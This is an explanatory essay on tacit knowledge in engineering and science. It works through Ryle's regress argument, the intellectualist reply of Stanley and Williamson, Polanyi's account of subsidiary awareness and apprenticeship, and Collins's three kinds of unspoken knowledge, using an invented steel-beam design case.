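# Tacit knowledge and engineering judgment: what design rules leave out and how it is passed on

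## Knowledge in rules and knowledge in people

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that a person or group uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Engineers and scientists depend on it as well as on their manuals, codes and papers. Philosophers, sociologists, historians and economists disagree about how much of it there is, how people pass it on, and whether more of it should be written down.

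In an invented but ordinary case, a new graduate in a structural engineering office has to size a steel floor beam that spans 12 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. Her analysis program gives a maximum bending moment (the turning effect of the load on the beam's cross-section) of 240 kilonewton-metres. She picks a beam that resists this with a safety factor of 1.5, and her design passes every strength check in the design code. A senior engineer glances at the picture of the bent beam on her screen and says the answer is wrong.

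It takes the two of them ten minutes to find out why. The graduate has modelled the ends of the beam as if they were welded rigidly to the columns, but the drawings show light bolted joints that let the ends turn. A beam whose ends can turn sags five times as far as one with fixed ends, and its largest moment is 360 instead of 240. The mistake has used up the whole safety factor, which is the ratio of the load a part is designed to bear to the load engineers expect it to meet.

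The code and the arithmetic were both correct. But the strength checks use whatever moment the user enters, and this one was calculated for end conditions that didn't match the drawings. The senior engineer can partly explain how she knew. The line on the screen was flat at the ends, and the sag looked small for such a long span. She could write a rule, "compare the end conditions with the drawings", but it would catch only this mistake and not others that she would probably also spot, such as a load in the wrong units or a missing brace.

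The code is *codified knowledge*, which somebody has set down in a form others can use without its author's help, such as a formula or a manual. Much of it consists of *design rules*, written instructions that fix or limit a design choice, for example by setting a minimum thickness or a required safety factor. The senior engineer exercised *engineering judgment*, the ability to decide well about a design where rules and calculations do not settle the matter. Judgment is often tacit, but an engineer can sometimes give complete reasons for a judgment, and much tacit knowledge, such as how to hold a welding torch steady, has little to do with design decisions.

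### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is the case, and that philosophers had either ignored knowing how or tried to reduce it to knowing truths. His argument challenges one explanation of the gap between the two engineers, which is that the senior one knows more facts and the graduate would do as well if somebody told her all of them.

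In his chess example, a clever player teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but may still play stupidly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Learning more truths would not be enough to make him play well.

A defender of the facts-only explanation can answer that the weak player never properly absorbed the maxims, since he failed to attend to the right one when he needed it during the game. Ryle thought that this answer leads to an infinite regress. His best-known statement of the argument is in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

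1. Suppose that an act is skilled only if the person first considers a rule for doing it and then carries the rule out.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly.
3. So, by the supposition, a person who considers a rule skilfully must first have considered another rule, about how to consider rules.
4. The same holds for that further rule, and for the one behind it, without end.
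5. Nobody could then ever begin a skilled act. People plainly do begin them, so the supposition is false.

At step 2, a person can pick the wrong rule out of thousands or fit the right rule badly to the case in hand. Both mistakes are familiar in a design office. Any rule is general, so it cannot specify every detail of the situation she faces, and a further rule about fitting rules to cases would be general as well. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) makes the same point with an instruction manual. Whoever follows the manual must already know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use them. If that knowledge also had to come from instructions, those instructions would need further instructions, without end.

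Ryle borrowed another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this as another premise and still does not see that the conclusion follows. More truths of the same sort will not help him, because he lacks the ability to move from one truth to another. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means having that ability.

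Ryle argued that following rules unconsciously does not explain expertise, and he called the appeal to it a shuffle. Even if the senior engineer had a hidden store of maxims, someone else could have the same store and use it foolishly, so the store would not explain why she uses it well.

Ryle's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. He accepted that the reasons for a skilled person's success can in principle always be stated, even where nobody manages it in practice. In his account, skilled practice comes first, and the rules that people extract from it are useful for teaching, in what he called "manuals for novices". Izaak Walton, Mrs Beeton and Aristotle drew their principles of angling, cookery and argument from people who could already fish, cook or argue.

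That last remark is too strong for engineering. Senior engineers consult the code all the time, because nobody remembers every load value and because the client, the builder and perhaps a court need to refer to the same figures. But the regress argument does not depend on that remark, only on the point that somebody must be able to use a rule without first consulting another.

Ryle also held that people learn such abilities through exercises, with criticism and examples from someone who already has the skill. He distinguished this training from drill, which teaches a circus seal to perform its trick perfectly but blindly. A trained person learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, so she can judge her own performance.

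### The reply of Stanley and Williamson

Ryle's distinction was the standard view among philosophers for decades. Then in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in their article *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a position philosophers call intellectualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, their case has a defensive half and a constructive half.

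The defensive half targets the supposition in step 1. A driver who knows that the light ahead is red can use that knowledge to brake without first deliberately contemplating it. Carl Ginet had made a similar observation in 1975 about a man who leaves a room and automatically turns the knob because he knows that this opens the door. If people can act on facts without first considering them, the regress does not start. Ryle would then have refuted only the idea that skilled people must recite rules to themselves, which an intellectualist can readily give up.

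This reply works against the argument as numbered above, but it is less clear whether it resolves the worry behind it. Brian Weatherson pointed out in 2017 that an act can be intelligent without being deliberate, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. Using the relevant fact, rather than one of thousands of irrelevant ones, looks like an intelligent act of this kind, so one can ask again what know-how guides it. Stanley counters that everyone has this problem, because if using a known fact takes know-how, then using know-how should too, and Ryle also faces a regress.

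The constructive half starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows the answer to a question, and the answer is a fact. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question of how she could make pasta, and one recipe is enough. In general, a person knows how to do something if there is some way of doing it that she knows is a way she could do it. Critics reply that this relies too heavily on English. French and Italian speakers can say that someone "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, which never introduces a question or a that-clause.

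A harder objection to intellectualism is that a person can know the relevant fact and still not know how to do the thing. For example, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right, so he now knows that he could swim that way. He may still drown if somebody throws him in. Intellectualists commonly answer that he knows the fact under the wrong "mode of presentation". He knows it as a spectator does, and to know how to swim he would have to grasp the same fact in a practical way.

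Several philosophers find this obscure, or suspect that "practical way" is know-how under another name. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the device does not solve the problem. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, argues that the old regress returns, because one can still ask what makes a person entertain the fact under the correct mode. She adds that the modern dispute misreads Ryle, who never meant to sort mental states into two types. Carlotta Pavese has made the most developed attempt to make the idea precise. She compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps small enough that the system can already carry out each one.

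The dispute is still open, but it matters less for engineering than one might expect, because neither theory settles how much of an expert's knowledge a manual could convey. If intellectualism is true, the senior engineer's skill consists in knowing facts in a practical way. On Pavese's version, this requires being able to execute the steps, and a graduate does not gain that ability by reading a sentence. If Ryle is right, he still allows that an observer may be able to state the principles of the skill.

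Stanley and Williamson (2017), in *Skill*, also grant that a scientist knows one theory is better than another through her skill at assessing theories. In the opening case, the senior engineer likewise uses her skill to learn that the result is wrong. She can easily tell anyone this, but she may be unable to pass on the skill itself.

### Can it be put into words, is that worth the cost, and is it reliable?

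Arguments about tacit knowledge often go astray because people move without notice between three questions.

Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, uses Georg Hans Neuweg's distinction between a weak and a strong sense of "tacit". Knowledge is tacit in the weak sense if the person who has it cannot state it but an observer can. For example, a physicist can write out the laws that a cyclist obeys without knowing them. Knowledge is tacit in the strong sense if nobody could state it under any circumstances. Even a true description may not teach the skill, since few people would learn to ride from the physicist's equations. So it matters whether someone who calls a skill tacit means that nobody can describe it, or that nobody can describe it in a way that lets a novice acquire it.

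Much knowledge may stay unwritten simply because writing it down costs too much, and it would then be a mistake to treat it as mysterious. The senior engineer could probably fill a hundred pages with modelling errors she has seen, though this might take her three months. Paying for that time would be foolish for an office with two graduates, but might be worthwhile for a body that writes design codes for a whole country.

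The word "know" can obscure whether knowledge is reliable because, as Ryle noted, saying that someone knows how to do a thing partly means that she tends to do it well. But a confident bad habit can feel exactly like skill to the person who has it. An engineer who has spent thirty years on steel frames may reject a correct analysis of a cable roof because the shape looks odd to her. Writing knowledge down does not make it reliable either, since a written rule can be wrong, or right only for the kinds of structure it was derived from.

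The answers can come in any combination. An expert's inability to explain her verdict is no reason to trust or distrust it, and experts' errors do not show that a rulebook could have replaced them. Someone who argues "this cannot be written down, so leave it to the experts" still needs evidence that the experts are reliable, and someone who argues "the experts are often wrong, so use the formula" needs evidence that the formula can replace them.

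### Four positions

Four views of the matter recur in what follows.

- Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that people know more than they can tell and that all knowledge, scientific theory included, has a tacit component.
- Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, holds that knowledge goes unspoken for different reasons, some of which people could remove by talking, while others lie in the human body or in the life of a social group.
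- Eugene Ferguson, an engineer and historian of technology, warned that engineers lose judgment when formal analysis crowds out experience of how real things look, fit and fail.
- Advocates of codification hold that people can write down most of this knowledge and often should, because others can then check it, copy it and correct it.

These views overlap more than their slogans do. An advocate of codification can accept the regress, and Collins agrees that a good deal of tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has troubled to say it. They come apart over more particular questions, most of them open to evidence:

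- Can a laboratory copy a difficult technique from documents, or does someone have to meet a person who has mastered it?
- Do safety factors and design codes keep the experience behind them, or do later engineers inherit the number without the reason?
- What did engineering schools gain and lose when they moved from the workshop to engineering science, the mathematical and physical theory that they now teach as the basis of the profession?
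- Can people who do not practise a field judge the work in it?
- What do apprentices learn from masters that the masters never say?
- When Nobel laureates train future laureates, do they pass on standards, or do the best students simply find the best teachers?
- Can anyone write down research taste, the judgment that guides which problems to pursue, which methods to try and when to stop, in a field as young as AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend?
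- Can machines learn judgment that experts have not written down?

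## Polanyi: we know more than we can tell

Ryle argued that skilled people do not work by consulting rules, and Michael Polanyi tried to explain what they do instead. As a chemist, he had come to think that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea, and that no firm rules settle when an experiment has refuted one. He looked to ordinary perception for the ability that rules left unexplained. He set out his theory in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and developed it in two papers, *Tacit Knowing* (1962) and *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). His slogan was "we can know more than we can tell".

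### Attending from clues to what they reveal

When a person looks at her finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger toward her eye, it seems to swell. Without the paper, it seems to stay the same size. The paper hides the surroundings, which she normally sees from the corner of her eye. Polanyi concluded that she relies on them to see the finger as constant in size.

Polanyi called her awareness of the finger *focal*, because she attends to it. Her awareness of the surroundings is *subsidiary*, because she relies on them to attend to something else. In his terms, she attends from the clues to what they reveal, which he called their meaning. We use tools in the same way. Someone feeling his way in the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against his palm. With practice he feels the tip touching things, although his hand still receives the same jerks.

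Polanyi thought that experts recognize things by the same process. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and a textbook list of symptoms is useless to them until they learn to apply it at the bedside. People can also say little about how they recognize a face. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only when they showed him a film of the man walking about.

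In the steel beam case, the senior engineer attended from the flat ends of the line on the screen to how the beam was supported in the model. She could name that clue afterwards, but she may also have relied on others that she could not name.

The theory also explains why attending to the parts of a skill disrupts it. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can become unable to play, and a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. If somebody says "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of her lips, the word loses its meaning. Polanyi thinks this is partly a matter of logic, because nobody can attend *exclusively* to a thing while relying on it to attend to something else. A performer who attended only to the elements of her skill would therefore be unable to perform.

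Attention is seldom so complete, and Polanyi admitted in 1966 that meaning is hardly ever completely lost. He also thought taking a skill apart could be useful. Motion studies, which break a movement into its elements, may help in training, as long as the learner then puts the elements back together.

### Subsidiary does not mean unconscious

Polanyi called awareness subsidiary because of how a person uses it, and he rejected equating the term with "unconscious". Subsidiary awareness can be faint or vivid. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, though he cannot state the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and his colleagues found that a person could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for him to feel. The experimenters detected the twitch only by amplifying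 the muscle's electrical signal a million times.

Polanyi found his most striking support in experiments by Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, published in 1949 and 1951. As he describes them, the experimenters briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they identified the wrong syllables. Lazarus and McCleary called this *subception*. Polanyi saw it as a case of attending from a clue to its meaning, since the subject relied on the syllable to expect the shock.

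The psychologist C. W. Eriksen challenged the results in 1956 but, by Polanyi's account, accepted them in a survey of the field four years later. Polanyi also wrote that he would not have relied so heavily on subception without the richer evidence he already had for his theory from the psychology of perception.

Even if the results are sound, they support only part of the slogan. The subjects could not name the cue, but the experimenters could, because they had chosen it. Polanyi noted that people can readily observe such cues once somebody has identified them. In a related experiment, some subjects consciously avoided the shocks, and they behaved differently from those who avoided them without knowing how. So the syllables were tacit only in Neuweg's weak sense, and the experiments give no example of a cue that nobody could ever state.

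### The bicycle

Polanyi began his account of skill in *Personal Knowledge* by claiming that a skilled performer follows rules "not known as such to the person following them" (quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). His best-known example was cycling.

A leaning bicycle falls over unless it turns towards the side on which it leans. Suppose that it leans at an angle θ from the vertical and travels at speed *v* round a curve of radius *R*. Gravity tends to topple it further, with an effect proportional to *g* sin θ, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. From the rider's point of view the turn throws her outwards, which tends to right the bicycle, with an effect proportional to (*v*²/*R*) cos θ. These balance when

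1/*R* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

The weight and height of the rider cancel out. At 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), a lean of 5° needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres, because halving the speed divides the radius by four. If the wheels touch the ground a metre apart, the rider has to turn the front wheel by roughly 2° at the higher speed and 8° at the lower one. For small leans, tan θ is nearly proportional to θ, which gives the rule in Polanyi's 1966 paper that the radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance.

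Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not make anyone a better rider. To use it consciously, a rider would have to measure her lean and speed, do the calculation and set the handlebars before the lean changed. Polanyi called such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". He compared it to what a person knows when wearing spectacles that swap left and right. The wearer knows that he only has to transpose what he sees, but he still goes about helplessly for days.

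*Why We Don't Know Know-How*, in ACM Ubiquity, describes a similar case. An expert cyclist named Destin received a bicycle with a gear that made the front wheel turn the opposite way from the handlebars. One sentence can explain what the rider must do differently, but he needed eight months of daily practice to do it. By then he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, though that skill came back in 15 minutes. The story concerns one man with a strong habit to overcome, so it is better evidence that instructions cannot quickly replace an old skill than that they cannot help a beginner.

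The bicycle example fits Polanyi's slogan less well than its fame suggests. Polanyi stated the rule in a single sentence, so it is at most tacit in the weak sense. It is also doubtful that a rider *knows* the formula, even tacitly. Her path conforms to it, but a planet's path conforms to the law of gravitation without the planet knowing that law. A rider might stay upright through a much cruder habit, such as turning towards the fall and turning further for as long as the lean keeps growing. The formula would then describe the result of her habit but little of what she has learned. Harry Collins makes a different criticism, that the formula is useless to riders only because people are too slow to apply it.

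### Why the apprentice has to trust the master

In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi's case for apprenticeship depends on the claim that skilled people follow rules they do not know.

1. A master follows some rules that she cannot state.
2. She therefore cannot teach them by stating them, but she follows them in front of her pupil whenever she works.
3. A pupil who watches and copies her can pick them up without noticing, including rules "not explicitly known to the master himself", as Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, quotes him.
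4. The pupil cannot tell in advance which parts of her performance matter, so he has to copy them before he can judge them.
5. He must therefore trust her way of working before he can explain why it works.

The last step depends on step 4, which Polanyi does not spell out. Suppose a master welder pauses for a second at the start of every seam and has never noticed it. If the pause lets the metal heat through, an apprentice who skips it because nobody has given him a reason for it will make weak joints, whereas if it is only a mannerism, copying it just takes him an extra second.

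Polanyi wrote, "To learn by example is to submit to authority," in a passage that Veritas Journal's *Quote of the Day* (2024) reprints. He added that people can absorb the hidden rules only if they surrender uncritically, to that extent, to imitating another person, and that a society that wants to preserve such knowledge must submit to tradition.

This sounds more authoritarian than Polanyi intended. Gulick points to Polanyi's distinction between general authority, which sets a field's presuppositions and leaves people to use their own judgment within them, and specific authority, which dictates conclusions. Polanyi thought specific authority would destroy science. Cannon, in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance*, reads Polanyi's general attitude to inquiry as trust that lasts until there is a good reason for doubt. On that reading, the apprentice copies the pause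 for now and may drop it once he understands welding.

The argument does not justify the word "only". Steps 1 to 3 show that a pupil *can* acquire hidden rules by imitation, but he might also find them himself. In the 1920s, for example, Japanese scientists took up a method of chick sexing that uses subtle visual cues to tell males from females soon after they hatch. Kojima, a poultry farmer from Nagoya, read about the theory and taught himself the skill by practising on chicks 60 days old, then 30 days old, and then younger and younger. Other people later learned from instructors, often with diagrams that they eventually stopped needing. After four to six weeks a new chick sexer might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and after some years 1,000 to 1,400 an hour with 98% accuracy. Kojima's practice supports Polanyi's view that reading is not enough, but he learned the rest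 by working with chicks, without a master to imitate.

Imitation also passes on mistakes. If the welder's pause overheats thin plate, her apprentices will overheat it too, and Polanyi's argument includes no way for a pupil to judge which masters to trust. A welder's apprentice can at least break some test joints, but in work where failures take decades to appear, a pupil may have little evidence except the master's reputation. How much apprentices absorb without noticing is an empirical question that later researchers have studied in workplaces.

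### Does "not while acting" mean "not at all"?

A pianist who would stumble if she watched her fingers can still say before she plays which finger takes which note, and publishers print such fingerings above the notes. Polanyi's argument about disruption shows only that a person cannot attend fully to a clue while she relies on it. It would show that nobody can ever put the clue into words only if nobody else could notice it and she could not notice it at any other time. That is not the case for the pianist's fingers or the shock syllables. A person may never be able to notice the tension in her own eye muscles, but a physiologist can measure it. Cannon says that people can specify some clues easily, others only with difficulty or in general terms, and others perhaps not at all. Polanyi's theory does not predict which clues belong in which group.

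In 1962 Polanyi considered the objection that people must be able to tell what they know, since they successfully teach skills. He replied that every instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by his own intelligent effort. Even someone who explains a word by pointing at an example relies on the pupil to see what it is an example of. If the pupil succeeds, he has discovered something that the teacher could not tell him.

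Polanyi supported this with a visual illusion. A room built with a lower ceiling at one end looks normal from a certain spot, so a boy standing at the low end appears taller than a man at the other. Hermann von Helmholtz had explained illusions as unconscious reasoning, which in this case would start from the premise that rooms are rectangular. Polanyi pointed out that one could equally start from the premise that boys are shorter than men and conclude that the room is crooked. The observer cannot tell from the premises themselves which one to use. He thought people see a normal room because of the combined weight of the thousands of normal rooms they have seen, most of which they cannot remember individually.

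The argument from the gap resembles Ryle's regress and is about as strong. But it applies to every instruction, including the steps for long division. Polanyi accepted this and concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. The argument therefore cannot show that some skills are harder to write down than others, which is what someone deciding whether to write a manual needs to know.

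The philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton raised a further objection in their book *Tacit Knowledge* (2013). Tacit knowledge has to be both tacit and knowledge, but if nobody can say what a person knows, it is unclear that she knows anything, and if somebody can say it, it no longer seems tacit. Thornton restates the objection in *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020), on his blog In the Space of Reasons.

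They think that Polanyi's distinction between focal and subsidiary awareness does not solve this problem. Polanyi wrote that he could pick out his own macintosh from twenty others without being able to say how. To generalize from this, he needs to show that people always recognize a thing through other features, and that they are not focally aware of those features. Thornton doubts both claims. A man may recognize his coat by looking straight at the way the sleeve meets the shoulder, and lack only a tailor's vocabulary to describe it. In other cases he may not know any further features at all. Polanyi filled such gaps by saying that people have subsidiary awareness of traces in the brain, which Thornton finds implausible. Neurology may explain how a man tells two colours apart, but the explanation need not describe anything he knows.

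Gascoigne and Thornton propose instead that tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that people cannot state in general terms but can express on the spot, by demonstration. A cook who makes white sauce by eye cannot write down how thick it should be before she adds the last of the milk, but she can stir it and say "that thick". Her knowledge has definite content, and she has conveyed it to anyone who can see what she means.

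Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of the book, gives the best reply on Polanyi's behalf. She argues that Gascoigne and Thornton confuse "subsidiary" with "impossible to put into words". She can drive a passenger to the airport while talking philosophy, relying on her driving skill without attending to it, and she could also teach the passenger to drive. On her reading, a person cannot articulate a clue while relying on it, but may well be able to at another time. Polanyi's main claim was that all knowing, including the use of explicit statements, relies on something in the background, and a written rule is not in use unless someone relies on it in this way.

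This makes Polanyi's theory consistent but weakens the slogan, which becomes the claim that we know more than we can tell *at once*. The confusion his critics identify is present in his own writing. "What is subsidiarily known is tacitly known," he wrote in 1962, before extending the word "tacit" to the whole process of relying on clues. Stephen Turner objects in *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014) that the critics' own proposal largely redefines the term and excludes most of Polanyi's examples.

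In practice the two views differ less than they seem to. Thornton grants that a demonstration works only for people with "eyes to see", which is very nearly the gap that Polanyi thought every pupil must bridge. When the senior engineer points at the screen and says that the line is too flat *there*, Gascoigne and Thornton would say that she has put her knowledge into words with the help of the picture, while Polanyi would say that the graduate still has to discover what counts as too flat. On either view, the same words in a manual, without the picture, would teach the graduate very little.

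## Collins: three reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

Polanyi left open which parts of a skill people could put into words, and Harry Collins made that his main question. In 1971 he wrote a master's dissertation on how British laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser, a process he thought was more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. When he later sent the work to a journal, a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge. Collins recalls in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), that he had never heard of it, but he put the term in his title. He came to see this as a mixed blessing, because Polanyi cared about personal understanding, whereas Collins cared about what groups know and how it spreads.

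### Starting from the explicit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) first explains what "explicit" means, because he could find nobody who had worked out what explicit knowledge is. He then sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit.

Collins's basic term is *string*, for any physical thing with a pattern that someone could interpret, such as ink on a page or sound waves in the air. A string has no meaning of its own, so a drawing of a bracket is useful only to someone who can interpret it, such as a machinist. In a symposium on the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), Collins explained that he avoided "symbol" because symbols already have meaning, and he did not want to assume what he was trying to explain. In his account, knowledge is explicit to the extent that strings can transfer it in the right circumstances.

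He lists four ways of making knowledge explicit:

- *Elaboration*: someone adds more words to an instruction that was too short.
- *Transformation*: someone turns one string into another, for instance by decoding a secret message into English.
- *Mechanization*: someone builds a machine that does the task.
- *Explanation*: someone gives a scientific account of how the task works.

People can mechanize or explain a skill without the skilled person saying anything. An engineer could build a robot that rides a bicycle even if the cyclist still could not say how to ride one. Collins ranks tacit knowledge as weak, medium or strong according to how much it resists being mechanized or explained.

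### Relational: nobody has said it yet

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell others but have not. Suppose a technician measures the stiffness of nylon strips. Her written protocol has two steps: clamp the strip and hang a weight on it. She also leaves new strips on the bench for a week before testing them, because nylon absorbs moisture from the air and becomes more flexible. Everyone in her laboratory does this, so it never occurs to her to write it down. A visitor who tests strips straight from a sealed bag will find them stiffer than she does and will not know why. Collins's term for this is "mismatched saliences", in which one person does not realize what the other needs to hear. Relational knowledge can also go untold because people keep it secret.

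One sentence would make the technician's knowledge explicit, and an engineer could then program a test rig to wait a week. But Collins doubts that people could ever put *all* their relational knowledge into words. They can state any item once somebody notices it, but there will always be more that nobody has noticed.

In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber (2013) calls this category an interloper, because if the technician knows about the moisture and fails to mention it, her knowledge is explicit and the visitor is merely ignorant. This is fair for secrets and oversights, but not for things the skilled person hasn't noticed either. For example, the technician may leave the strips out only because her predecessor did.

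But in that case, it is doubtful that she knows anything about moisture at all. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) raises this doubt about Collins's own laser study, in which scientists built lasers with one suitably short electrical lead because they had copied a design that had one. They did not know that its length mattered. Thornton thinks that they succeeded by copying and that nobody had any knowledge of the lead, tacit or otherwise.

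Collins's best defence is that the category describes how an ability spreads. Until somebody states the missing knowledge, a learner can get it only by spending time with people who have the ability. To the learner, it feels the same as knowledge that nobody could ever state.

Some evidence suggests that relational knowledge is common. In the Polanyi Society symposium, the physician Stephen Henry describes how he and his colleagues filmed routine medical appointments and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the participants' comments concerned things they had not noticed at the time, such as a patient's own way of communicating. But the method favours this result, because people in the interviews could report only what they were able to put into words once the film had drawn their attention to it.

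### Somatic: the body can do it

Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but the person cannot describe. Collins counts the brain as part of the body. His main example is balancing on a bicycle. People react too slowly to steer by Polanyi's formula for balancing, but a robot with faster reactions might be able to.

Collins also uses cycling on the Moon to argue that this limit depends on human bodies and their surroundings. Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to topple. If gravity were weaker still, a rider might have time to do the calculation.

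Collins treats typing the same way. Skilled typists slow down if they think about where the keys are, and Polanyi would have counted this as evidence about the structure of knowledge. Collins replies that it is evidence only about people, since a machine could scan a clean printed page and type it out as fast as any human without having to ignore the keys.

A welder keeps the tip of her torch a few millimetres from the metal, but she cannot say how her hand corrects itself when it drifts. Automatic equipment can hold the same gap by measuring the voltage across the arc, which rises as the gap widens. So an outsider can in principle describe somatic knowledge, and a machine can do the same job by other means, but the description would not steady an apprentice's hand. Collins would not say that the machine *knows* how to weld, because he reserves knowledge for beings that share human social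 life.

### Collective: the group's way of doing things

Riding a bicycle safely through a city takes more than balance. The rider also has to know when a driver's glance means he will let her through, and how small a gap she can take without seeming rude or mad. Collins calls this kind of knowledge collective tacit knowledge, which a social group holds and which people acquire only by taking part in the group's life. In an article quoted in Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that traffic conventions vary hugely between places and periods, and that nobody could describe them in moment-to-moment detail.

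Builders rely on the same kind of knowledge when they read "make good" on a drawing of a concrete wall. In a car park this means filling the holes, while in a museum's entrance hall it can mean days of patching until nobody can see the repair. A longer specification could list colours and tolerances, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular patch was acceptable, and what clients accept changes over time.

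Collins distinguishes two kinds of action to explain which work machines can take over. A person can repeat a *mimeomorphic* action by making the same movements again. Copy typing is one of his examples, and tightening forty identical bolts would also qualify. In a *polimorphic* action, the movements have to change with the social setting. An engineer who must tell several clients about a design error cannot send them all the same letter, because wording that reassures one may insult another. A machine can reproduce mimeomorphic actions without understanding anything, but polimorphic actions depend on understanding the situation.

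A physical skill may involve both bodily (somatic) and social (collective) tacit knowledge. Collins points out that a martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat. The people who practise the sport decide which moves are right, and this would not be one of them.

In 1995 the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi claimed that a company had made a master baker's tacit knowledge explicit and built it into a home bread-making machine and its manual. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by analysing what happens when people make bread with and without the machine. In Collins's view, a machine can take over much of what a baker does, but it cannot judge whether the finished loaf is close enough to what people want.

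People easily overlook this because they make up for the machine's shortcomings without noticing. The owner of a bread machine chooses the flour and decides that a dense loaf is good enough for toast, but still credits the machine with knowing how to bake. Collins calls such help "social prosthesis".

Taber doubts that collective knowledge has to stay unspoken. If people can detect the cues that show what is appropriate, he argues, they could in principle write them down and program them into a machine. Collins answers that meanings keep changing as people use them, so no fixed table can give the meaning of a string. That is a good reason to expect any list of conventions to go out of date, but a machine might keep up by continuing to learn from people, as a newcomer to a city does.

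Collins wrote in 2011 that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allowed that some genius might explain it scientifically tomorrow. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several cities, and language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Both are obvious tests of his claim.

### What belongs to the person

Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. Cats hunt and trees grow leaves without anyone telling them how, and for nearly all of the universe's history explanation did not exist. The ability to explain how something is done is therefore rare, and relational and somatic knowledge look fairly ordinary by comparison.

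Collins thinks the knowledge that is hardest to put into words belongs to the group. Polanyi's apprentice picks up hidden rules by watching one master, but for Collins the most important thing an apprentice gains is membership of a trade. He would expect a pupil with one brilliant master and no other colleagues to miss some of this knowledge. Taber quotes Collins's aim to "demote the body and promote society" in the understanding of knowledge.

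The philosopher Charles Lowney, another contributor to the Polanyi Society symposium, thinks Collins overlooks the inventiveness of individual skill. A fighter's body may find a new and correct response to a blow he has never met, and a jazz musician's hands may help find the next chord. Lowney also understood Collins to classify the master craftsman's skill as relational.

Collins replied that this was a misreading, because the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in a single activity. In the steel beam example, the senior engineer's knowledge of the end conditions was relational, because she could have warned the graduate about them. Her ability to recognize a wrong shape faster than she could say why would be somatic. Knowing whether a permitted sag would still bother the people in the office is collective, because their reaction depends on what they are used to.

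The reply corrects the misreading but only partly answers the objection. A group may set the standard for judging a fighter's response, but this does not explain how he found that response. Collins wants to know why a group takes up one idea and ignores another, and he says he has no interest in how individuals create things. Polanyi is more useful for understanding a single engineer's flash of insight.

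### Turner: does the group share anything?

Collins's argument depends on the members of a group sharing collective knowledge. Stephen Turner accepts that people learn from one another but denies that this proves they share any such thing. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) compares Collins's argument with older theories in the tradition of Kant, which confused claims about what *must* be so with factual claims about groups. It would not follow that people share something hidden just because they may seem to need it to understand each other.

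Turner argues that a social account, in which each person separately adjusts her habits until other people stop objecting, explains everything that Collins wanted collective knowledge to explain. Suppose two cyclists ride safely through the same city, one having learned by following her brother and the other from two years of drivers honking at her. They stop and go at the same moments, and each can predict what the other will do. Separate adjustment could produce all of this, and their underlying habits might still be quite different.

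Collins's treatment of machines makes Turner's position more plausible. In his *Introduction* to the collection *Understanding the Tacit*, Turner attributes to Collins the principle that two things can do the same job without similar internal causes. Collins relies on this principle when he says that a robot could balance a bicycle differently from a human. If the principle holds for a robot and a human rider, it should also hold for two human riders.

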